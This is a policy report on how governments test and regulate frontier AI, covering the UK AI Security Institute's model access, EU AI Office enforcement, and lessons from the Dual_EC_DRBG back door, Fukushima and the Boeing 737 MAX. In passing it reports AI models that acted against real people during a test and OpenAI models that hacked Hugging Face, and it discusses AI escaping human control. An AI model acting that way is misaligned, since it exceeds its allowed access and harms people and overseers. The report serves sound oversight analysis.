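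The Mythos results also gave British diplomats something to offer other countries. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work and named France, Germany and Canada as possible partners, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute had coordinated the international network of testing bodies since December 2025, a minister told MPs in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The researchers had attracted the interest, but the network's ten members still had to agree on a text. The network finished its first testing guidance in July.

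### The letter of 29 November

The institute's most prominent advice is the four-page letter that de Zoete and Burnikell sent to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026. They wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models. As a result, they said, the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They added that current safety techniques had significant limitations, and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they were "highly uncertain" about this.

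Burnham read out that conclusion the next day to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of House of Commons committees. He kept the words about uncertainty, but also said in his own, stronger words that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point.

The government responded the same day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out four principles on which Burnham wanted international agreement, alongside more modest practical measures. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good purposes.

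| Measure | Who has to act | New duty for AI developers to submit models for testing? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by the Prime Minister | Ministers | No |
| "Manchester Compact" on AI, for agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 | G20 governments | No, unless governments later legislate |
| Proposals for new international standards | The UK institute | No |
| Transparency and independent evaluation | AI companies, at the Prime Minister's request | No |
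| £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services | Government | No |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Essential services, data centres and IT providers | No |

The institute could gain a good deal from the new £500 million, since its planned budget is only £60 million a year. But the money also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and the Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to testing.

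It is hard to tell how much the letter changed. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. By November he was putting it at the top of the G20 agenda, but he had other reasons to act. A cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date.

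Officials could hardly have planned a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic programme overnight, so they had probably prepared most of the response before the letter arrived. Burnham had talked to the institute in the preceding days, and those conversations may have influenced him more than the letter. The letter then gave him public support for his policy from the government's own experts. He had listened to the institute's warning, but its directors gained no new power over the companies they were warning about.

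### Answering to Parliament

Burnham also sent the Liaison Committee a two-page letter about AI, which his office published that evening (Burnham, 2026, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). The Commons Business and Trade Committee had waited much longer to hear from the institute. On 8 July 2026 it questioned three ministers in what its chair, Liam Byrne, called the final panel of its inquiry into AI, business and the future of work (Business and Trade Committee, 2026, transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*). That month it also asked to meet the institute.

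The institute did not confirm the request for almost two months, then proposed a date during the party conference recess. On 7 September Byrne wrote to Henry de Zoete that the meeting was central to gathering the evidence the committee needed, and that "this is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". He asked for an answer by 15 September and sent a copy to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan.

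The institute had some excuse. The government broke up its parent department in July, its new director started in August, and at the end of July its staff were dealing with the models that had acted against real people during a test. But arranging a meeting with MPs is ordinary work for officials, and the institute employed about a hundred people outside its technical teams. Hiring more researchers would not have helped. If anything, the episode suggests that a body can handle Parliament badly even when it has plenty of officials.

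Ministers had to answer for wider policy. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the OpenAI models that had hacked Hugging Face. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what developers had to report after such an incident and how confident the government was in their pre-release testing. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. A researcher could help answer the testing question, but only a minister could say whether the government planned to legislate.

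### Seventeen days without early access

Decisions in Washington had already strained the voluntary system by the time Onwurah wrote. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The next month Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

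British ministers still presented early access as a national strength. In June, one told the House of Lords that the institute was one of the few organisations to have had access to the Anthropic models Mythos and Fable before their release. In August, Narayan called such access "really, really unique" and said Britain shared it only with the United States, according to IT Pro's *UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*.

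Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported on 9 September that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about this in the Commons, Burnham acknowledged that AI posed national security risks, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

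On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the affected models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

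A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official gave another reason, "because they're American companies", and said the same policy had applied to every new frontier model. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Mythos and Fable, unless American testers had finished with those models even earlier.

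On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported this the next day. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute probably went without some models for longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by 9 September at the latest, 32 days before the Telegraph's report.

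The institute could presumably still use a publicly released model as an ordinary customer, but it would get the model after everyone else, with the safeguards switched on, and too late to warn the developer before launch. It could not do even this with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic initially offered that model only to some American organisations.

The institute's technical skill could not prevent this. Companies had shared models with it for almost three years because they found its tests useful, and its officials had turned that goodwill into working agreements. Those agreements gave the institute no right to a model when the US government asked the companies to withhold it. The request appears to have had no legal force either, but the companies had much more to lose by refusing the US government than by letting down the UK institute.

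It is unclear why Washington changed its mind. Burnham had met Donald Trump in New York on 22 September, before the request became public, and British officials may have pressed for access afterwards. The Trump administration was also becoming more favourable to safety measures. On 9 October, two days before the Telegraph's report, its AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Only ministers and diplomats could argue for access, though the institute's reputation may have made that easier.

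### Whether to give the UK institute legal powers

The loss of access revived the question of whether the institute should have legal powers. The government once planned to put it on a "statutory footing" to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Such an Act of Parliament could make it harder for a later government to close the institute or change its purpose, but it would not necessarily require companies to hand over their models.

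Labour had gone further in its 2024 election manifesto, promising binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that this promise was based on predictions of danger, and that models such as Mythos have since shown the danger to be real.

Ministers have mostly avoided saying whether they will give the institute statutory powers or make testing compulsory. When an MP asked about statutory powers in July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should control most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention powers for the institute (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In October 2025 another MP asked about compulsory testing before release, and Narayan pointed to the institute's voluntary work with developers. When an MP called voluntary commitments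 insufficient in the Commons in May 2026, a minister again cited rules at the point of use, according to Westminster Brief. Narayan went a little further in August, telling Reuters that the government would look at regulation to force testing if that seemed the right way to protect the public.

The first argument for legal powers is that they would improve access to models. A law could set a date by which testing had to begin and require developers to provide the version of a model that has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. It could also cover models that companies use internally before release, where the institute itself says risks are now emerging. It would apply to every large developer, whereas a voluntary system puts most of the burden on those that cooperate.

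Legal powers would also make it easier to publish unfavourable findings. A body that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation has a reason to soften its findings, because an offended company might not share its next model. The institute's published results on Mythos and the OpenAI models were blunt, so there is little sign that it has softened them, though outsiders cannot see any findings it has chosen not to publish.

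The government's usual objection is that the danger depends on how people use a model. A hospital and a bank face different risks from the same chatbot, and their regulators know those risks best. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, said it was monitoring the recent hacking incidents and was already in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic. The objection is sound for most AI products but weaker for a model that can attack computer networks, because criminals who misuse it do not answer to a sector regulator and the damage may come before any regulator learns of it.

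A more serious worry is that compulsion would damage the institute's relations with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it details of their safeguards that they do not make public. If the institute's findings could lead to a fine, company lawyers would probably review every answer and approve only what the law required. This fits Crawford and Sobel's model, in which people reveal less as their interests diverge from those of the person they are advising. A legal duty to produce documents would make up for some of the lost information, but engineers often learn most from informal conversations that no law could easily require.

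The institute would also need to hire investigators to prepare cases for court, since it has none, and some of its researchers might have to write evidence instead of designing tests. A separate regulator could enforce the rules while the institute continued to test and advise. This would reduce the problem but not remove it, because companies would still know that the institute could pass on its findings.

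American control over the models limits what any British law could achieve. Suppose Parliament had required developers to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI could have cited that law as a reason to refuse the White House's request for models they wanted to sell in Britain, or they might have delayed the British launch until the American review was over. The law would have had no effect on Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. It would also have had little force against a formal American order like the one Anthropic received in June, because a company based in San Francisco would almost certainly obey its own government first.

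Legal powers would therefore be most useful against a reluctant company and least useful against a foreign government. There is still a reasonable case for a narrow duty to share the most capable models before they go on sale in Britain. It would have covered several of the models launched in September, and would require little new work from companies that already cooperate.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the institute less dependent on early access. It could write the requirements for private firms that test AI for power stations or hospitals, and the national accreditation service could then certify the firms that met them. The institute's free testing software could become the standard tool. This would give the institute influence without forcing AI companies to do anything, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that ministers would first have to widen its remit. Ministers also would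 not learn from this work what an upcoming model can do before its release.

### How the EU AI Office enforces the law

The EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission the kind of powers that Britain is debating, and the Commission exercises them through the EU AI Office. The Commission can start by asking a company questions and go on to order changes, but the case can stop at any point if the company satisfies it.

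| Step | What the AI Act allows | Main staff |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Demand documents about a model and how the company tested it | Legal officers, with technology specialists who know what to ask for |
| Evaluate the model | Obtain access to it, including its source code, and appoint outside experts | Technology specialists |
| Demand changes | Tell the company to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Legal officers, using the specialists' evidence |
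| Impose a fine | Up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Legal officers |

The office began using these powers in August 2026 with its first requests for information. For models on the market before August 2025, however, the Act gives companies until August 2027 to comply, so the office can fully apply the rules only to newer models in the first year of enforcement.

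In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The best-known change was a delay to the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in recruitment. The delay did not remove the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The proposal also sought to make the office responsible for AI products that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. This would give the office a clearer role but also many more products to examine.

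### Whether Brussels has enough technical staff

Critics of the office complain that it has too few people who understand the technology. The Commission reports more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, but does not say how many are lawyers, policy officers or technology specialists. It told the European Parliament that most of the safety unit came from technical backgrounds, which implies about 20 to 40 technical people in that unit, compared with over 100 at the UK institute.

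Axel Voss's complaint about the total headcount was therefore fair, although some lawyers and policy officers outside the safety unit also work on the Act. The Commission's reply answers the suggestion that officials without technical training do nearly all the safety work, but it doesn't address Harry Law's concern about people who know how companies train and deploy models. Someone with a computer science degree and ten years in administration has a technical background, but may never have trained a large model.

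The comparison with Britain is somewhat unfair to the office. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The office can demand to see that work and check it for gaps, which takes fewer people than testing every model from scratch. The UK institute has no right to see a company's own tests, so it has to do more of the work itself.

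Even so, a team of this size could soon be overstretched. If the office has 25 technology specialists and a serious investigation occupies two of them full time, twelve investigations would leave one person to follow new models, answer ministers' questions and help write guidance. The Commission's plans suggest that it wants a larger team. It advertised about 40 enforcement posts for 2027, which would roughly double the enforcement team of 36 that Stan counted in August. Many of the recruits will be lawyers, operations specialists and paralegals, so fewer than 40 will be technology specialists.

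The office also still had no lead scientific adviser when Delescluse's appointment was announced in 2025. An adviser could tell the head of the safety unit that a company's explanation made no sense, and would have the standing to be believed. Without one, that job falls to more junior specialists, who may find it harder to contradict their managers or a famous laboratory.

Outside experts can fill some of the gaps. The AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can have up to 60 members under the Commission's rules of March 2025. If the panel suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU, it can send the Commission a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. Scientists can therefore issue a formal warning without an official's permission. But panel members have other jobs and can't spend months investigating a company.

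In 2025 the Commission also invited contractors to bid for about €9 million of technical work on AI safety, covering risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI. Contractors can build tests faster than the Commission can recruit its own staff to do so. The office's specialists still have to check the tests, because the Commission will be responsible for the result if a company challenges it.

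### Defending a decision in court

A company fined under the AI Act can challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. No court has yet judged a dispute about what a frontier model can do, but the Commission's competition cases give some idea of what could go wrong. Its competition department has lost important cases despite having far more lawyers and economists than the AI Office has staff.

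In 2009 the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer manufacturers. The EU's General Court annulled the fine in 2022, in *Intel v Commission*, finding that the Commission's economic analysis was incomplete and did not prove that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient competitor. The Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024, 15 years after the original decision. AI companies would replace their models many times in such a period.

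An AI company could attack a safety test in much the same way. It might argue that ten attempts were too few, that the testers had given the model unrealistic tools, or that a textbook would have helped a criminal just as much. A researcher has to supply the answers for a legal officer to present to a judge, preferably before the test begins. The UK institute's practice of approving its experiments, and the claims they could support, in advance would be useful here too.

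In 2022 the General Court annulled the Commission's €997 million fine on another chipmaker, Qualcomm, partly because of failings in the Commission's analysis and partly because it had not properly recorded its meetings and calls with other companies. Qualcomm therefore could not check whether those conversations contained anything that would have helped its defence. Better economists would not have solved the record-keeping problem. The AI Office plans to hire paralegals as well as people who can test models, and the paralegals matter because a company could overturn a sound technical finding if the office kept poor records.

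## When agencies relied on outside experts: cryptography, nuclear power and aviation

The EU AI Office mostly checks tests that AI companies run on their own models. Regulators in other fields have worked like this for decades. A company or another agency tells them a product is safe, and knows far more about it than they do. Regulators who cannot check the claim have to trust it, even when whoever made it gains from being believed.

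Official inquiries have examined in detail three failures involving reliance on outside experts, which concerned a US cryptographic standard, Japan's nuclear regulator and the Boeing 737 MAX. All three cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can show how such reliance fails but not how often it does.

### A random-number generator with a suspected back door

NIST, the measurement agency that now houses the US center, writes the federal government's cryptographic standards, which companies around the world also follow. In 2006 it published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers. Computers use such numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages the keys protect. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

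The generator uses two fixed, public points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, s. In each round it releases most of the digits of sQ as its random output and uses sP to make the next secret number. Someone who sees the output normally learns nothing about sP.

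But suppose that whoever chose the points started with Q, picked a private number d, and set P equal to dQ. Then

d × (sQ) = s × (dQ) = sP

Someone who knows d can multiply the output by d to get the next secret number, and then predict all the generator's later output. On the smallest of the standard's curves, the generator holds back 16 of the 256 binary digits, so the attacker's computer has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which it can do quickly. Nobody can tell from P and Q alone whether anyone knows d. The NSA supplied both points and did not say how it had chosen them.

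NIST had several warnings. According to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), members of the industry committee that first drafted the standard knew by 2005 that it could contain a back door. In 2006 researchers showed that the output was not quite random. NIST could have fixed this by holding back more digits, which would also have made a back door impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST agreed. In 2007 Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly described the possible back door. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and that it would not withdraw the method.

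NIST reversed its position in September 2013, after documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. It advised against using the random-number generator and asked its advisory committee to review how NIST wrote standards. In April 2014 it announced that it would remove the generator, Physics World reported.

The committee appointed seven outside experts, who each wrote an assessment. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thought it highly likely that the NSA had built a back door into the generator. He also found that nobody on NIST's staff at the time had expertise in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the generator. NIST's cryptographers were short of time and concentrated on the methods they understood best, so they deferred to the NSA on the generator.

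NIST's staff admitted to the panel that they had asked whether they thought there was a back door, when they should have asked whether to approve a method that could have one. Only the NSA could say whether a back door existed, but any competent cryptographer could have judged whether to approve the method, because published work had already shown that a back door was possible.

A shortage of experts cannot be the whole explanation. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the panel, noted that NIST staff had asked a security company in 2004 where the points came from, and heard that the NSA had told the company not to discuss it. Somebody at NIST was suspicious enough to ask, but the agency went ahead. Preneel called NIST negligent, though he had not seen enough documents to judge whether it was complicit. Steven Lipner of Microsoft pointed to poor record-keeping, which had let objections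 go unanswered. He urged NIST's staff not to defer to people from other agencies because of their rank or experience.

The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST employ more cryptographers. The committee said NIST could keep taking the NSA's advice, but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers and a member of the panel, wanted NIST to hire cryptographers and mathematicians with strong reputations of their own.

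Ignoring the NSA altogether would have had drawbacks too. In the 1970s the NSA advised on an earlier encryption standard, DES. Some of its changes protected DES against a kind of attack that academic researchers discovered only years later. But it also pressed for a shorter key, which made DES easier to break and obsolete sooner. An agency without its own experts would have had to accept or refuse the NSA's advice as a whole.

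NIST had also used outside experts without depending on any one of them. It chose a replacement for DES through an open competition, in which cryptographers from many countries submitted designs and had good reason to expose weaknesses in each other's. NIST still needed staff who could follow the arguments, but it did not have to match the NSA's knowledge. It later ran a similar competition for encryption that can withstand quantum computers, and published the first resulting standards in 2024.

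People outside the agency that supplied the generator could also exploit its weakness. Felten warned that a malicious insider at a software company could substitute different points and gain the same power as the agency. In December 2015, Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, disclosed that someone had added unauthorised code to its firewall software. Outside researchers found that the intruder had replaced the point Q.

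### Japan's nuclear regulators

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Its cooling systems failed and three reactors melted down. The plant's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power at home and abroad. Many NISA officials were generalists who changed posts every two or three years, so they could move between promoting nuclear power and regulating it without staying long enough to become experts on reactors.

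Japan's parliament, the Diet, appointed an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and academic. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) described the accident as man-made and preventable. It linked the lack of expertise at the regulator, NISA, directly to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. NISA had postponed new rules and let operators apply others voluntarily.

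The commission found that regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the risk, but gave it no specific instructions. Regulators had earlier told the power companies that they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification for this decision.

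NISA depended on the industry for its rules as well. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) cited research which found that NISA had no full-time technical experts able to draw up comprehensive regulations and relied largely on retired or active engineers from nuclear companies. These engineers had the necessary knowledge, but stricter rules would have cost their current or former employers money.

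NISA's lack of expertise is hard to separate from its lack of independence. TEPCO admitted to falsifying reports in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998, and better engineers at the regulator might have caught some of them. But NISA also failed to tell power companies about American requirements for handling accidents more severe than a plant's designers had planned for. The American regulator had made these requirements public, so passing them on took no great technical skill. A more likely reason for that failure is that NISA was part of a ministry that wanted more nuclear power.

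A separate inquiry by the Japanese government put more weight on staff numbers. The investigation committee's *Executive Summary of the Final Report* noted that NISA could spare only a few people for exchanges with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the American regulator, because domestic administration came first. It recommended that a new regulator train its own specialists and employ managers who could make good use of them.

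In September 2012, Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which was attached to the environment ministry but had more legal independence. New rules barred senior regulators from moving to the economy or science ministries, which promote nuclear power, and limited their ability to take jobs in the industry. An official who expects to return to a ministry has a reason not to offend it. The Diet commission had wanted such a "no-return rule" to have no exceptions.

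The rule makes hiring harder, because a civil servant who joins the regulator gives up other possible careers. Advisers on the NRA's organisation said it hindered the recruitment of highly qualified staff, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry forum. The best candidates from the economy ministry may also have the most to lose by leaving it for good.

In March 2014 the NRA absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a separate public body that had supplied NISA with technical analysis and inspections. The merger roughly doubled the regulator's staff, to about 1,000. Its engineers now worked in the same organisation as the people who used their work, so an engineer who disagreed with a licensing decision could raise it with a colleague instead of sending a report to another agency.

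More staff did not immediately produce good inspections. Claims Journal (2016) reported that a 2016 international review found Japan's inspection rules so rigid that inspectors could not move freely around a plant or respond quickly to a problem. The regulator's chairman, Shunichi Tanaka, accepted that the agency needed to improve its inspections and staffing. Japan introduced a new inspection system in 2020.

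The NRA still borrows staff from private companies. Their number has risen significantly since 2012, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by CNIC, a group that campaigns against nuclear power. Some work in the departments that license reactors, although the rules bar them from handling matters that concern their own employer. CNIC acknowledged that borrowed staff are a fairly small share of the regulator's 1,064 employees. Even a regulator of that size evidently cannot find all the knowledge it wants among career officials.

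In November 2024 the NRA refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active geological fault underneath, although the operator had argued that there was no such danger. This refusal, the first under the post-Fukushima rules, is some evidence that the NRA can reject an operator's technical claim. The absence of another serious accident is weaker evidence of good regulation, because most of Japan's reactors stayed shut for years after 2011.

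### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft design before American airlines can use it. The law allows the agency to delegate much of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who check the design on the government's behalf. The FAA used to appoint these employees individually. Under a newer system, which Boeing joined in 2009, the manufacturer selected and managed them.

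Delegation saves the government money. In 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all of the work in-house would take roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know their own designs better than government officials do. Congress had repeatedly encouraged the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law passed in October 2018, so a shortage of government engineers was partly a political choice.

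Three weeks after that law passed, a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had added MCAS to make the new model handle like older 737s, so that pilots would need little extra training.

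The FAA then invited experts from nine foreign aviation authorities and NASA to join its own staff in examining the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), chaired by a former head of the US accident investigation board, reported that the FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had about 45 people, around two dozen of them engineers. They supervised roughly 1,500 Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf.

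The review found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge whether Boeing had tested it properly. Boeing had described the system in pieces across several documents, and nobody had assessed it as a whole. The review recommended that the FAA employ enough experienced engineers that it would never have to delegate work because it was short of them. It also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on employees who were supposed to act for the government.

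A report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) described how important facts did not reach the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because they feared that calling it a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. One of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA agreed to this.

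Boeing later made MCAS much stronger, increasing the maximum distance it could move the horizontal stabiliser, part of the aircraft's tail, from 0.6 degrees at a time to 2.5. The FAA officials who decided what training pilots needed did not learn of the change in time. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator test one of its test pilots had taken more than ten and judged that such a delay could be catastrophic. Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about the test and did not report it.

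These employees had reason to stay silent. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the employees with delegated authority who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said in response to another question that they worried about the consequences of reporting it. The delegation model assumes that an expert's bias is fixed, but Boeing could increase it because it controlled the expert's pay and career.

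The House report also found cases in which managers had overruled the FAA's own specialists, who had understood the problem. On the 737 MAX, specialists worried that fragments from a failing engine could cut the cables that control the rudder, but managers accepted Boeing's argument that the design did not need to change. On the 787, specialists objected when Boeing removed some of the lightning protection from the wings, and managers again sided with Boeing.

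The FAA also made a serious misjudgment after its own staff had analyzed the risk. Following the first crash, they estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the 737 MAX could have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. Managers, who had already told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. Hiring more engineers would have helped the FAA understand MCAS earlier, but managers would still have decided how to respond to the estimate.

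The committee's Republicans did not endorse the report, which relied on documents that investigators sought because they suspected wrongdoing. Its central finding about MCAS is still convincing because the international review, which had different members and a narrower technical task, reached much the same conclusion.

### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it.

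| Problem before the crashes | Change in the 2020 law |
|---|---|
| Boeing chose the employees who acted for the FAA | The FAA has to approve each one |
| These employees had limited contact with FAA engineers | The FAA assigns them advisers from its own staff |
| Boeing managers could put pressure on them | Interference can lead to a fine |
| The FAA delegated work on systems it did not fully understand | The FAA must review the safety assessment before it delegates work on critical new features |
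| Boeing left out important facts about MCAS | Manufacturers must disclose information critical to safety |

The law also authorised money for engineers, software experts and specialists in how pilots behave.

Results have been mixed. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated staff had made retaliation harder but not impossible. It also found that many Boeing employees did not share senior managers' confidence in the company's safety culture.

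By then Boeing had had another failure. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed. This was a manufacturing fault, so it isn't a direct test of the law's changes to design approval, but it does suggest that the FAA still relied too heavily on Boeing to check its own work.

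The FAA responded by sending more inspectors into Boeing's factories and limiting how many 737 MAX aircraft the company could build each month. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft again, a power it had withdrawn after the crashes. Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks. This arrangement saves inspectors' time and gives them a regular chance to compare Boeing's results with their own.

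### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which once regulated nuclear power in the United States, had more than enough expertise. It ran the government's nuclear weapons programme and owned the laboratories where much of the world's reactor research took place. A 1954 law required it both to encourage a private nuclear industry and to protect the public from that industry's hazards. The AEC put its regulatory staff in a separate division in 1961, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both tasks.

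*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how these aims came into conflict over emergency cooling. A reactor that loses its normal cooling water needs a backup supply to prevent a meltdown. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, the AEC's laboratories found that most of the backup water failed to reach a model reactor core, which pointed to a possible weakness in the reactors the AEC was licensing.

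The AEC issued temporary rules in 1971, then held public hearings that lasted more than a hundred days. Researchers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were strict enough. The AEC office that paid for safety research had been moving money towards a new type of reactor it wanted to promote. In December 1973 the AEC adopted somewhat stricter rules, including a lower limit on how hot the fuel's metal casing could get in an accident.

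The Atomic Energy Commission did not need to rely on the industry for technical knowledge. Its own researchers checked the claim that emergency cooling would work. But its leaders also wanted nuclear power to expand, and they were slow to act on bad news. Public hearings helped because they let outsiders question the researchers without going through the agency's leaders.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, moving its research and weapons work to a new energy agency and its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that some of the AEC's promotional outlook had survived at the new regulator, which had inherited many of the AEC's staff. The regulator's independence came under renewed doubt after the removal of a commissioner and two senior officials in 2025, according to a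 participant in a discussion reported by the Center on Global Energy Policy.

### What carries over to AI

The EU AI Office could end up relying on a company's evaluation of its own model, as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS. The office could protect itself by repeating a few important tests each year without telling companies in advance which ones. Even a small technical team could do that, and companies would have to assume that the office might check any claim.

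The US center is part of NIST, the agency that approved Dual_EC_DRBG. If an intelligence agency or an AI company told the center that a safeguard was sound but refused to explain why, the center could repeat NIST's mistake of asking whether the claim was probably true. A safer rule would be to endorse only safeguards that the center's staff or independent researchers can examine. Staff need less expertise to notice that a claim can't be checked than to prove it false.

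Japan's experience supports the UK institute's practice of employing researchers directly instead of leaving them in a separate technical body. It also shows that generalist officials who move on every two or three years can leave an agency short of knowledge, as can researchers on two-year contracts.

A ban on returning to a former employer would hurt recruitment more in AI than it did in Japan. The NRA could recruit from a large civil service in which many people expected to spend their whole careers. An AI researcher planning to spend two years in government would probably refuse the job if the law prevented a return to industry.

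The older agencies had other advantages that AI bodies lack:

| Field | Can the agency keep a product from use? | Agreed ways to show that it is safe | Record of past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | No, but it can withdraw its approval | Strong for some designs, including mathematical proofs | Patchy, because successful attackers stay quiet |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Detailed engineering rules | Few severe accidents, many minor faults |
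| Aviation | Yes | Detailed engineering rules and flight tests | Long and thoroughly investigated |
| Frontier AI | The EU AI Office can; the UK institute and US center cannot | None for the most serious risks | Short |

The most important difference is probably that AI safety lacks agreed methods. Under American aviation rules, a catastrophic failure is acceptable only if engineers expect it less than about once in a billion flight hours. An FAA engineer who had known the full facts about MCAS could have used established methods to show that one sensor was not enough. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for the chance that an AI model will help someone build a weapon or escape human control. A government body could therefore hire excellent researchers and still be unable to say whether a company's safety claim was correct.

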